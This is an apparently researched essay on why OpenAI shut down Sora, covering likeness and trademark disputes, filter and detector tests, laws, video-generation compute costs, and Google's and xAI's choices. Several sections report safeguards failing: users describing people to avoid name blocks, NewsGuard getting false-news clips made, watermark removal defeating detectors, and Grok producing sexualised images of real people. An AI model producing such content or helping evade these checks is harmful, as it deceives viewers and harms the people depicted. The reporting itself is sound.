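The clips of Martin Luther King Jr. did the most damage. They showed him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and acting out racial stereotypes, and they spread well beyond the app. Fortune (2025) quotes his daughter Bernice King's objection that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda had already asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. *OpenAI Tightens Sora Protections to Guard Likenesses and Voices* reports that George Carlin's family also complained to OpenAI.

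On 16 October 2025, just over two weeks after the launch, OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced that Sora would block videos of him while the company strengthened its rules for historical figures. OpenAI said that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting such people, but that their estates should have the final say.

The free-speech argument has some merit, since film-makers and satirists have long portrayed the dead without asking their heirs. But OpenAI's solution left it to the dead person's family or estate to find the clips and complain, much as its first copyright rule had put the work on the studios. By the time they complained, people had copied the clips to other sites.

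King's heirs were also unusually well placed to object. In a 1982 case over plastic busts of King, they persuaded Georgia's Supreme Court to recognise that the right to control commercial use of a person's name and likeness survives death. California gives heirs this control for 70 years after a death. Robin Williams died there in 2014, so his family's rights would last until 2084.

### Bryan Cranston and the actors' union

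Sora should have refused to depict Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, because he was alive and had not recorded a cameo. Users made videos of him anyway during the invitation-only launch, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. OpenAI has not explained why Sora failed to block the videos. Users may have described him without naming him, as they could with Pikachu.

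Hollywood's talent agencies were already angry. United Talent Agency had said that artists were owed "controls, protections, and rightful compensation" (quoted in MPR News, 2025). On 20 October the agency joined Cranston, the union, OpenAI, Creative Artists Agency and the Association of Talent Agents in a much friendlier joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret for the videos, said it had improved its safeguards and promised to respond quickly to complaints, and Cranston thanked the company.

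The statement, reposted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections*, says OpenAI has an opt-in policy for voices and likenesses. OpenAI had had that policy since the launch, so it was mainly promising to enforce it. The signatories also backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give Americans a federal right to control digital copies of themselves.

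Over the following months OpenAI gave people more control over their cameos. By March 2026, they could turn on stricter limits that prevented embarrassing scenes or major changes to their appearance, which might have helped Notopoulos. But OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), a guide published the day before the closure, also describes a new, looser rule that let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they declared that everyone shown had agreed. OpenAI filtered these videos more strictly than cameos but relied on the user's word about other people's consent. A company about to give up video for fear of lawsuits over faces would be unlikely to accept this extra risk, although the guide's writers may not have known that Sora was closing.

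### The lawsuit over the name

The name of OpenAI's consent feature, "cameo", also led to a lawsuit. A Chicago company called Cameo has sold personalized celebrity videos, such as birthday greetings and marriage proposals, since 2017. On 10 October 2025 it asked OpenAI to choose another name. OpenAI refused on 22 October, and Cameo sued for trademark infringement on 28 October.

In November Judge Eumi Lee temporarily barred OpenAI from using the word "cameo". To get the order, Cameo had to show, among other things, that it would probably win the case, which meant showing that customers were likely to confuse the two services. In its *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order*, the court noted that Jake Paul and Mark Cuban had offered greetings through Cameo and had also opened their likenesses to Sora's users. A fan could get a birthday video of either man from both services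 and might not know which was real. OpenAI pointed to the Sora watermark, but the judge thought viewers might still assume that the companies had become partners.

OpenAI renamed the feature "characters". On 14 February 2026, Lee extended the ban until the end of the case, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Wong's *OpenAI blocked from using Cameo name for its AI video features* reports that OpenAI had argued that "cameo" merely described the feature, and that a spokesperson denied that anyone could own the word.

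OpenAI appealed on 11 March, 13 days before it announced the closure. It may still have expected to need the name, or its lawyers may just have been keeping the option open, since a company generally has only 30 days to appeal against such an order. OpenAI dropped the appeal on 16 April because Sora had closed. The suit was still going ahead at that point, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of 'Cameo' Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026), so OpenAI may yet owe Cameo damages for the weeks it used the word.

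None of this gave OpenAI much reason to close the app. It had already complied with the order by changing a label.

### False news, violence and hate

Before the launch, OpenAI tested Sora's filters with thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden videos. It made the videos on a version of the model without the usual restrictions, then ran the filters on them. The filters caught 95.1% of the violent clips, 96.8% of the extremist or hateful ones and 98.4% of the sexual ones that used a real person's likeness.

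Even a small failure rate matters in an app whose users made almost seven million clips a day. If people tried to make one forbidden violent video for every thousand clips, there would be about 7,000 attempts a day. Filters that performed as they had in the test would miss about 340 of them.

OpenAI's published results have no category for false news, which the company NewsGuard tested in October 2025. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reports that NewsGuard's analysts asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims, five of which came from Russian disinformation operations. Sora made 16 of the videos. According to The Decoder, all the claims had been circulating online between 24 September and 10 October, so the analysts were requesting videos that a propagandist might have tried to make that month.

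The 80% figure is the share of deliberate attempts that worked, and doesn't measure how much of Sora's feed was false. Even if the 20 claims were a random sample of current falsehoods, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 90%, though even at the low end it was easy to get Sora to make fake news.

RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) reports that researchers made videos of mass shootings and bomb scares with Sora, then told the Guardian that its safeguards were effectively "not real". A civil rights group documented racist, homophobic and misogynistic videos and blamed the lack of an explicit ban on "targeted hate". These findings prove that such videos existed, but without a count, they do not show how common the videos were.

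### One word, two versions of Sora

OpenAI had more control over what people saw in its own app than over what other companies made through the API. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (Flathers, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference could be. The researchers gave Sora 2 the one-word prompt "Depression" 100 times in one week of November 2025, 50 times in the app and 50 times through the API. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the videos by what happened in them.

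Of the 50 videos made in the app, 39 told a story of recovery, compared with 7 of the 50 made through the API. The app's videos grew brighter as they went on and had about three times as much movement as the API's, which stayed dark and fairly still. Both sets used the same few images, including hoodies, windows and rain, and 98% of the people in the videos were alone.

The researchers attribute the difference to the app's extra layers of software, which can rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. They could not see inside OpenAI's system, so they could not tell whether the app added hopeful endings for safety or to make the clips livelier. A hopeful ending is not always safer, since a patient who is not getting better may find it hard to watch. But the study suggests that OpenAI could steer the app away from troubling videos without retraining the model, and that its API customers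 got a less filtered version.

### Watermarks and detectors

NewsGuard took 20 Sora clips that made false claims, removed their watermarks with one of the free tools available, and asked three chatbots whether the clips were AI-generated. Without the watermark, Grok failed 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%, according to The Decoder. With the watermark in place, Gemini made no mistakes, Grok failed 30% of the time and ChatGPT 7.5%, so OpenAI's own chatbot was recognising Sora videos mostly by their watermark.

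Specialised detectors have a milder form of the same weakness. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) tested ten models, some built to detect AI video and others more general, on 6,500 real and AI-generated clips. The researchers erased the watermarks from some AI clips and added fake ones to some real clips. Neither change should make much difference to a detector that has learned to recognise flaws in the picture itself.

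The detectors' accuracy on Sora 2's videos fell by 11 to 14 percentage points when the watermark was removed. It fell by 3 to 6 points for two other generators, Pika and Open-Sora 2, and the researchers attributed the difference to Sora's more prominent logo. Erasing a logo can leave smudges that might confuse a detector, but a control test showed that this accounted for at most two points of the drop. Retraining the detectors to address the problem recovered three or four points.

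A visible label helps an ordinary viewer who comes across an unaltered clip, but it does little against someone who intends to deceive. That person can also add a Sora logo to genuine footage to discredit it. OpenAI had internal search tools for tracing a video, but a person scrolling through TikTok could not use them.

### The laws that applied

American legal protection for people's likenesses was patchy when Sora came out. Most but not all states have some right of publicity, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website. California, one of the stricter states, has since January 2025 required consent for many realistic digital copies of dead celebrities in videos and recordings, with exceptions for uses such as satire. Damages start at $10,000. OpenAI would also have struggled to rely on the 1996 law that shields websites from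 most suits over what their users post, because its own model made the videos, though courts have yet to settle that question.

The Take It Down Act, a federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. From 19 May 2026, it also required social platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Sora app closed 23 days before that deadline. Every social network in the country had to meet the same deadline, and OpenAI already had a system for reporting videos, so the timing is only weak evidence that the law led to the closure.

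The European Union's AI Act was also due to require machine-readable marks on AI-generated video from August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed giving existing systems more time. A California law with similar aims was due to take effect the same month. OpenAI had put such marks on Sora's videos since its launch, so it had already done much of the work needed to comply.

### Whether the risk closed Sora

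The best evidence for the liability explanation is that some OpenAI staff warned before the launch that Sora could harm the company's brand and cause safety problems. Their warnings soon proved correct. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted against videos of dead celebrities only after their families and the actors' union protested. Every such dispute took up lawyers' and executives' time while the company was hoping to go public.

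But OpenAI launched the app despite those warnings, and the disputes over faces, like those over copyright, peaked in October 2025. By the time OpenAI closed Sora, it had resolved its disputes with Cranston, the union and King's estate, and was letting users do more with photographs of real people.

OpenAI has never given legal or safety risks as its reason for closing Sora. Its public silence proves little, because admitting this would have helped people suing the company, but OpenAI did not mention these risks in its known messages to staff either.

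The closure of the API is harder to interpret. If the trouble had come from strangers sharing fake videos in a public feed, OpenAI could have closed the feed and kept selling the model to businesses. But the API had fewer safeguards, so OpenAI would have had good reason to close it too if it wanted to remove the risk entirely. Two objections to the copyright explanation also apply here. OpenAI sold API access for five more months, and it kept ChatGPT's image generator, which can also produce fake pictures of real people. A scandal over faces also doesn't force a company to give up video, since xAI kept its video generator after a far worse scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

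Risk could still have made Sora less worth keeping. In the earlier example with invented figures, an hour on one chip earned OpenAI a profit of $7 from coding and $2 from a film studio's videos. If lawyers, moderators and possible damages added $1 to the hourly cost of video, that $2 would fall to $1, but OpenAI would have chosen coding either way. The risk would have changed the decision only if video had been almost as profitable as coding, and an app that was mostly free and losing users was far less profitable.

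The safeguards also used chip capacity. Some of Sora's filters examined a video only after the model had finished making it, so OpenAI paid the full cost of generating any clip they blocked. Stricter rules on faces and characters probably led to more blocked clips and more frustrated users. The disputes of October 2025 may therefore have contributed to the closure the following March by raising the cost of each video that people did get to watch.

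## What it cost to make a Sora video

Two very different figures for Sora's cost circulated after the closure. PetaPixel wrote that the app cost $15 million a day to run, while Jin and Toonkel reported in The Wall Street Journal that it was losing about $1 million a day. At $15 million a day, OpenAI could hardly have kept a mostly free app running, even if it had no other use for the chips. It could have sustained a loss of $1 million a day, in which case the closure looks more like a decision to use the chips where they would earn the most. OpenAI has never published the cost of a clip, but researchers have measured how much chip time and energy similar models use, and those measurements can be used to roughly check both figures.

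### How the model makes a clip

OpenAI's technical report on the first Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), describes a transformer that works on "spacetime patches" of compressed video. OpenAI did not publish the model's size. Alibaba's open model Wan 2.1 works in broadly the same way, and *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025) sets out its arithmetic in full.

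In their tests, a Wan clip has 81 frames of 720 by 1,280 pixels and lasts a little over five seconds. With three colour values for each pixel, that comes to about 224 million numbers. Wan works on a compressed version of about 5 million numbers, each summarising a small area of the picture over about four frames. Sora also had a network that compressed video in space and time, according to Papernotes' *Sora Technical Report*, a summary of OpenAI's document.

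The software treats the compressed clip as a set of patches, each covering 16 by 16 pixels over about four frames. A Wan clip has about 76,000 patches.

To make a new clip, the software fills all the patches with random numbers, like the static on an old television. A separate network turns the user's prompt into numbers. The transformer then uses the prompt to estimate which part of the patches is noise, and removes some of it. It repeats this 50 times, gradually turning the static into a scene. Wan runs the transformer twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, for a total of 100 passes, and uses the difference between the two results to keep the clip close to the prompt. Finally, a decoder turns the finished patches back into ordinary frames.

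In every pass, the transformer compares each patch with all the others, an operation called attention. This helps keep a jacket the same colour throughout the clip, or make a ball reappear after it rolls behind a wall. The Sora team told Sequoia Capital that working with pieces of space and time helped the model learn that objects still exist when they are out of view.

### Why longer and sharper clips cost so much more

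The model compares every patch with every other patch and with itself, so the number of comparisons grows quickly as a clip gets longer. Four patches need 16 comparisons, and eight need 64. Wan's 76,000 patches need nearly 6 billion. A clip twice as long has twice as many patches and needs about 23 billion. The model repeats these comparisons in every layer and on every pass.

Doubling a clip's length quadruples the attention work, but some of the other work only doubles. By Delavande and colleagues' formula, attention accounts for about 84% of the transformer's work on a standard Wan clip, and doubling the length multiplies the total by about 3.7. Raising the resolution increases the work faster because it usually increases both height and width. Doubling both gives four times as many patches and 16 times as much attention work.

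The researchers checked the formula on a single Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies use. They varied the resolution from 256 by 256 pixels to 3,520 by 1,980, the length from 4 to 100 frames, and the number of denoising steps from 1 to 200, changing one setting at a time. Time and energy rose roughly with the square of the number of patches, as predicted, and the formula's average error was 14% or less. Halving the number of steps halved the time, which is why companies try hard to train models that need fewer steps.

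OpenAI's choice of a ten-second clip therefore raised the cost considerably. On the same model, two five-second clips would have cost little more than half as much as one ten-second clip.

### Text is cheaper to generate

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token it uses the earlier ones, but it does not process the whole answer 50 times. In tests reported in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the average chat answer was 717 tokens long, while a Wan clip had 76,000 patches.

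Generating text also uses a chip more efficiently than generating video when many people are waiting. A single user's answer leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units idle, so the operator can process hundreds of answers together. Chung and colleagues ran up to 512 conversations at once with a mid-sized text model on one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, and found that grouping them could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. A single video already keeps a chip busy, so making several at once saves almost nothing.

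One study measured the energy use of 46 open models on H100 and B200 chips, using the most efficient setting found for each. On the B200, an average chat answer took 184 joules, while a video took between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules, as much as 140 to 6,300 chat answers.

The gap narrows when the text model has to reason. On graduate-level science questions, the models wrote about ten times as much and used an average of 4,625 joules per answer, so a video took only as much energy as 6 to 250 answers. The coding agents that OpenAI preferred to Sora can write far more than that in one job. OpenAI was moving its chips to work that also needed a lot of computing, but that customers were willing to pay for.

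### Measurements on open models

Delavande and colleagues also compared seven open models at their normal settings. They gave each model 50 prompts and ran every prompt five times on one H100, after two warm-up runs. The energy figures include the computer's main processor and memory as well as the H100.

| Model | Frame size (pixels) | Clip length | Denoising steps | Time on one H100 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
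| AnimateDiff | 512 × 512 | 1.6 seconds | 4 | 0.7 seconds | 0.14 Wh |
| LTX-Video | 512 × 704 | 5 seconds | 40 | 10 seconds | 3.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-2B | 480 × 720 | 6 seconds | 50 | 51 seconds | 9.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-5B | 480 × 720 | 6 seconds | 50 | 2 minutes | 25 Wh |
| Mochi 1 | 480 × 848 | 2.8 seconds | 64 | 4 minutes | 52 Wh |
| Wan 2.1, small | 720 × 1,280 | 5.4 seconds | 50 | 7 minutes | 90 Wh |
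| Wan 2.1, large | 720 × 1,280 | 5.4 seconds | 50 | 31 minutes | 415 Wh |

The clip that used the most energy took almost 3,000 times as much as the one that used the least. The two are hardly the same product, though, and the researchers did not judge how good any of the videos looked. The two versions of Wan are a fairer comparison because they had the same settings. The large version, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), used more than four times as much energy as the small one, which has 1.3 billion.

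Estimates of energy use can differ widely even for a single model. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of research on AI's environmental effects, repeats a figure from MIT Technology Review of 3.4 million joules for a five-second CogVideoX clip. That is about 940 watt-hours, or 37 times the larger CogVideoX figure in the table. Both figures may be right, because CogVideoX has several versions that differ in resolution and frame rate. An energy figure for "an AI video" is therefore of little use without the model and settings.

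The tests didn't include Sora 2, which also made sound. They used the public code for each model, without many of the shortcuts a commercial service would add. For Wan, the researchers mention reusing calculations between steps, which can make the model up to 1.62 times as fast, and rounding numbers more coarsely, which makes it about 1.27 times as fast. Together, these could roughly halve the cost.

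### From chip time to dollars

Electricity accounts for only a small part of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 415 watt-hours for the large Wan model's clip would cost about 4 cents. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) lists 2026 rental prices for an H100 of $0.0006 to $0.0022 a second, or about $2 to $8 an hour. At those prices, renting one for the 31 minutes would cost about $1.10 to $4.10.

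Commercial models seem to use much less energy. Coignion and colleagues reproduce estimates by Jegham and colleagues for an eight-second clip at 720p, all converted to a single H100. The large Wan model would use 383 watt-hours, ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 would use 102, and Google's Veo 3 would use 31. Jegham and colleagues based these estimates on the models' likely designs and on what outsiders can observe, because neither ByteDance nor Google lets researchers measure its chips.

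At Seedance's efficiency, the eight-second clip would take nearly nine minutes of chip time and cost between $0.30 and $1.20. A ten-second clip needs about 50% more computation and would cost between $0.50 and $1.70. At Veo 3's efficiency, it would cost about $0.15 to $0.50. Sora 2's cost could be anywhere in this range or outside it. OpenAI probably paid less than the listed rental prices because it buys in enormous quantities, but generating sound would have added to the cost.

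An operator also pays for chips while they sit idle. Coignion and colleagues recorded the videos on Sora's public feed for 54 days between February and April 2026, and found that videos appeared on average at 62% of the rate in the busiest hours. A service with enough chips for its busiest hours would leave more than a third of their capacity unused on average, unless it had other work for them. OpenAI had plenty of other work, so it may have wasted less.

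(The same feed gained about 61,000 public videos a day. Most were five seconds long and low in resolution, unlike the app's ten-second clips, so the researchers may have been counting videos from the older Sora website. Their number is a poor guide to how many clips the app made.)

### What OpenAI charged

Until the API closed, OpenAI charged developers $0.10 for each second of standard Sora 2 video, or $1 for a ten-second clip. OpenAI's *Sora 2 Pro* lists prices of $0.30, $0.50 or $0.70 a second for the better, slower version, depending on resolution, so ten seconds at the highest resolution cost $7. These are retail prices, and OpenAI's own cost could have been higher or lower.

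OpenAI's general price list also had a table with half these rates, apparently for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and do not need right away. At those rates, the standard clip would have cost a developer 50 cents. A provider can run batch jobs during quiet hours, when its chips might otherwise be idle.

App users paid less. From 30 October 2025, they could buy ten more videos for $4 after using up their free ones, according to Engadget's *OpenAI now sells extra Sora credits for $4*. That was 40 cents a clip, before Apple took its share. Most clips were free, and a user could make 30 free clips a day at the time. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, wrote on 30 October that "the economics are currently completely unsustainable".

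If a clip cost OpenAI 50 cents to make, the company made money at the API's standard price and lost money on every extra clip it sold in the app. If a clip cost $1.30, OpenAI lost money on both. Companies sometimes sell below cost to win customers, so the cost of a clip can't be worked out from these prices.

The efficiency of other video models gives a rough idea of what OpenAI could earn from an hour on one H100 chip, which rents for $2 to $8. At Seedance's efficiency, the chip could make four or five ten-second clips an hour, and OpenAI would have collected less than $5 for them through the API, which is within the range of the rental cost. At Veo 3's efficiency, it would have made about 15 clips and OpenAI would have collected $15, a good return. In that case the API was probably profitable, and OpenAI gave it up because it expected to earn even more from something else.

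### Fifteen million dollars a day

The $15 million estimate came from Forbes in November 2025. Forbes started with an estimate of about $1.30 for a ten-second clip, from an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, and multiplied it by about 11.3 million clips a day to get just under $15 million a day. It derived the number of clips from the app's downloads and an assumption about how many people made videos and how often.

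Both numbers were guesses from outside the company. The $1.30 is possible but near the high end of the range for a commercial model. The clip count looks too high, because the Sora team spoke of almost seven million a day that autumn. With seven million clips at the analyst's $1.30 each, the daily cost falls to about $9 million. At 50 cents a clip it would be $3.5 million, and at 15 cents about $1 million.

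The number of chips is another reason to doubt the Forbes figure. At the rental prices above, $15 million a day would pay for between 79,000 and 289,000 H100s. Coignion and colleagues estimate that all the world's text-to-video services together need about 73,000 in 2026, for both training and making videos. They call this a lower bound and assume shorter, less sharp clips than Sora 2's, so it doesn't rule out the Forbes figure. But it would be surprising if one app with a million daily users needed more chips than that.

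Forbes was also describing the app near its peak. By spring, OpenAI had cut the free allowance to six clips a day, and Sora had lost at least half of its daily users. In late March 2026, PetaPixel still gave the $15 million as the cost of running the app, without saying that it was an old estimate.

Some investors would have accepted a large early loss. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*, an article about the Forbes report, quotes the Mizuho analyst Lloyd Walmsley, who called it "a classic internet playbook" to build an audience first and find ways to make money from it later. This approach works best when each extra user costs almost nothing, as on a social network where people upload their own videos. Each extra Sora user could make several clips a day, and OpenAI had to pay to generate all of them.

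### One million dollars a day

Jin and Toonkel attribute the lower figure to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. They do not say what period it covers or what it includes. It may count only chips, or also salaries, moderation, lawyers and part of the cost of training.

The $1 million a day is also a loss, meaning cost minus revenue. The Decoder and others reported it as the cost, which is correct only if Sora earned nothing. The error is probably small if the revenue came from the app alone, since people spent only about $12,000 a day in it in January. But OpenAI may also have counted API sales or part of what people paid for ChatGPT subscriptions as Sora revenue. If those were worth $500,000 a day, for example, Sora would have cost $1.5 million a day.

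The Journal's count of fewer than 500,000 users, probably daily users, came from Similarweb, not OpenAI. The table compares the two figures, using OpenAI's 2025 spending of $34 billion, which Stan reports, citing the Financial Times.

| | Forbes, November 2025 | The Wall Street Journal, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per day | about $15 million | about $1 million |
| What it measures | estimated cost of making clips | reported loss |
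| Daily users at the time | about 1 million | under 500,000 |
| Amount per daily user | about $15 | about $2 |
| Amount over a full year | about $5.5 billion | about $365 million |
| Share of OpenAI's 2025 spending | 16% | 1% |

A cost of two dollars a day for each user is believable. It would pay for four clips at 50 cents each, which is within the free allowance of six a day, or one or two clips at the $1.30 that Forbes used. So the Journal's source and the Cantor Fitzgerald analyst could both have been roughly right, at different times. Most of the gap between their estimates could come from a fall in the number of clips, and OpenAI may also have found ways to make each one more cheaply.

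Running costs alone could have forced the closure if Sora cost $15 million a day, which would have been almost a sixth of everything OpenAI spent in 2025. If it cost $1 million a day, OpenAI could have afforded to keep such a small video app running, because investors were still offering it far more money than that.

Still, if a loss of $1 million a day all went on chips, it would pay for between 5,000 and 19,000 H100s at the listed prices. OpenAI could easily find the money, but during a shortage it would be harder to find another 5,000 chips for a coding service with customers waiting.

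### What training cost

Training was an additional cost, and OpenAI has not published what it spent to train either version of Sora. The best-known public figure for training a video model is for Open-Sora 2.0, an open project that has no connection with OpenAI. Its developers reported in 2025 that they had trained it for about $200,000, less than Sora was losing in five hours.

That figure is a poor guide to OpenAI's bill. Open-Sora started from an existing image model, so somebody else had already paid for much of the training. The figure covers chip time for the successful training run, but not salaries or failed experiments. Open-Sora also makes short, silent clips, while OpenAI had to train Sora 2 to produce sound as well.

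Other models cost much more to train. ByteDance reported using 665,000 hours of H100 time for Seaweed-7B, a fairly small video model, which would cost between $1.4 million and $5.3 million at the same rental prices. The largest training run that Coignion and colleagues consider, for a model with 30 billion parameters, used nearly four times as much energy. It would cost up to about $20 million and require about 3,500 H100s running for a month.

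Experiments and abandoned attempts can cost more than the final training run. Coignion and colleagues cite two studies of other kinds of AI model, in which this earlier work added about half the cost of the final run for a team with a well-tested method, and up to 40 times the cost of the final run for one with a new design. A company could therefore accurately report a low cost for its final training run after spending far more on the research that led to it.

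Even $20 million is only about three weeks of Sora's reported losses. So the training run that OpenAI cancelled in March was probably much larger than any of these, or OpenAI was more worried about tying up the chips than about the cost.

### The cost of success

OpenAI had planned to put video into ChatGPT, which had at least 800 million weekly users. If 1% of them had each made one ten-second clip a day, that would have been eight million clips a day, slightly more than the Sora app made when it was popular. At 50 cents each, the clips would have cost $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. At 15 cents, they would have cost about $440 million a year. OpenAI could have reduced the cost by limiting video to paying subscribers, but it would then have reached far fewer people.

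OpenAI was thus reportedly losing $1 million a day on an app that most people had stopped using. It could afford that loss, but it had little reason to want the app to grow. It had not found a way to make most users pay, so nearly every new one would have added to the loss, as well as taking up more chips.

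## Google and xAI stayed in video

Like OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI had to pay for the chips that generated their users' clips, but neither left video when OpenAI did in March 2026. The Information later wrote that they "forged ahead" while OpenAI cut projects that needed many servers. Google has since released new video models and lowered its price. xAI kept its generator, Grok Imagine, through a scandal much worse than any of Sora's. But in November it laid off most of the people who worked on the tool, for reasons that seem similar to OpenAI's.

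### What Google released

In the first weeks after the closure, Google kept adding video to products people already used. Around April it put its Veo 3.1 model into Google Vids, a video editor aimed mainly at offices (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Vids is making it easier to create longer clips with Veo*). In June it let Vids users extend a typical eight-second clip by eight seconds and make several clips at once.

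Outlook Business' *Sora Is Dead!*, citing The Hollywood Reporter, described Google as effectively the only major company left in AI video with meaningful scale. This is true only among American companies, since China's Kling had more monthly users than Sora in March. The article also noted that Google had no licences from the owners of films and characters, so it was staying in video without the legal protection that OpenAI had sought from Disney. Disney had already sent Google a cease-and-desist letter.

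Google's newer video model is Gemini Omni, which can combine text, images, sound and video to make or edit a clip. In August, Google added version 1.1 Flash to Flow, its film-making tool. *Google Flow just got much better at turning ideas into finished videos* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that users can now choose a clip's first and last frames, make quick low-resolution drafts for fewer credits, and export the result in 4K.

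Version 1.2 Flash followed on 5 November. Its clips last from 3 to 15 seconds (the limit had been 10), and 720p video costs $0.07 a second, 30% less than before, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026). The old price must have been about $0.10, the same as OpenAI charged for standard Sora 2. Google cut its price six weeks after OpenAI stopped selling video to developers, whereas a company with no serious competitors might have raised it.

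Google may have become more efficient, or it may have accepted a smaller profit. On Alibaba's Wan, a 15-second clip takes more than twice as much computation as a ten-second one, but Google charges only one and a half times as much for the longer clip on Omni. Unless Omni's computation rises less steeply with clip length than Wan's, its longest clips earn Google the least per hour of chip time.

Drafting at 360p should save Google a lot of computation. A 360p frame has a quarter as many pixels as a 720p frame, and a five-second draft needs only about a tenth as much computation as a 720p clip, according to the formula that Delavande and colleagues derived for Wan. Users can also ask for changes to a finished clip's background or lighting without regenerating the whole clip, then upscale only the final version to 1080p or 4K. Sora users who disliked a clip usually had to pay for another full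 attempt or use up part of their free allowance.

Google gives away less than OpenAI did, and it has no equivalent of Sora's free social network. At first, only subscribers to Google's expensive Ultra plan could use the new model in the Gemini app, though free users could try some of its features in Flow and Vids (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

### Why Google's sum comes out differently

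Google designs many of its own AI chips, called TPUs, which probably makes its computing cheaper than OpenAI's. But this explains less about its choice to stay in video than it seems to. In the earlier example with invented figures, an hour on a chip cost $3, and OpenAI could sell it to a film studio for $5 or to a coding customer for $10. If the same hour cost Google only $2, it would make $3 from the studio and $8 from the coding customer. Coding would still earn $5 more, so a company with too few chips for both should still choose coding.

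Google also seems to have too few chips. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Google rents computing power from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for about $800 million a month. Musk said on 28 November that Google wanted to rent more. Google would not pay a rival nearly $10 billion a year if it had many idle chips of its own, yet it still uses some of its chips for video.

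Google's other businesses make a bigger difference. It sells advertising, and it offers Omni inside Google Ads. An advertiser might make a 15-second clip for about a dollar and then pay Google $500 to show it on YouTube. Google would want that customer even if it lost money on the clip. One of its demonstrations for Omni 1.2 is aimed at this kind of buyer. From one photograph of a model and pictures of three outfits, the software makes a 15-second video in which the model turns all the way round in each outfit.

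In the invented example, an extra $6 an hour from advertising would raise Google's profit on video from $3 to $9, above the $8 from coding. OpenAI had no comparable business, and Sora clips that people reposted on YouTube brought viewers to Google. Google had also put a version of Veo into YouTube Shorts, its feed of short videos, two weeks before the Sora app came out, so it didn't have to build a new audience.

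Research may also cost Google less. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had complained that work on Sora did little for the models behind ChatGPT. Google DeepMind's official *Veo 3.1* page still offers Veo but lists it among the "specialized models", while Gemini Omni appears in the main Gemini family with the slogan "Create anything from anything". If Omni shares much of its design with Google's other Gemini models, video research could improve those models too, avoiding the problem Brockman described. But the shared name is weak evidence of a shared design, since Google could simply be using its best-known brand.

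Finally, Google can afford to lose money on video for a long time. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025. A year of losses at Sora's reported rate of $1 million a day would be less than 0.3% of that. OpenAI was already making large losses and had to raise the money from investors.

### The Grok image affair

Grok is xAI's chatbot, and Grok Imagine is its tool for making images and short videos. Both are closely tied to X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which gives xAI an audience for what people make with them. That connection also made the January 2026 affair very public.

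In late December 2025, X let people use Grok to edit pictures that others had posted. Users began replying to photographs of women with requests to put them in bikinis or take off their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly in the replies. Some of the people in the photographs were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. From that sample, it estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The second estimate is less exact because it is based on only about a hundred images in the sample, while the first is based on thousands.

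Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines later that week. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations.

At first xAI did no more than limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office dismissed this as turning the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes for any user, and that X would stop users from making such pictures in countries where they were illegal. The three Asian countries had lifted their blocks by early February, after xAI promised better safeguards.

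xAI kept Grok Imagine after the scandal, most of which concerned still pictures. In early February, it released version 1.0 of the tool, with ten-second videos at 720p. It said that people had made more than 1.2 billion videos in the previous 30 days. That is about 40 million a day, roughly six times what the Sora team reported at the app's height. The count is xAI's own, and it doesn't measure how many of the videos anyone watched.

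The affair also didn't drive users away from Grok as a whole. Its AI features had about 117 million monthly users on 31 March, up from 89 million at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). Those totals include people who only used the chatbot, so they show little about demand for video.

In June, SpaceX filed the S-1 that contains these user figures. OpenAI filed in the same month. SpaceX approached investors with a video product that several governments were investigating, while some commentators thought OpenAI had wanted to get rid of a legally awkward one before going public. Musk is unusually willing to fight regulators, so other executives might have chosen differently. Still, SpaceX's example makes it hard to argue that Sora's much smaller troubles left OpenAI no choice.

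### xAI's retreat in November

On 23 October, Grok Imagine presented a seven-minute AI version of the *Odyssey* as the first episode of a series. The film was made with Wonder Studios and the director Dev Walker, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026).

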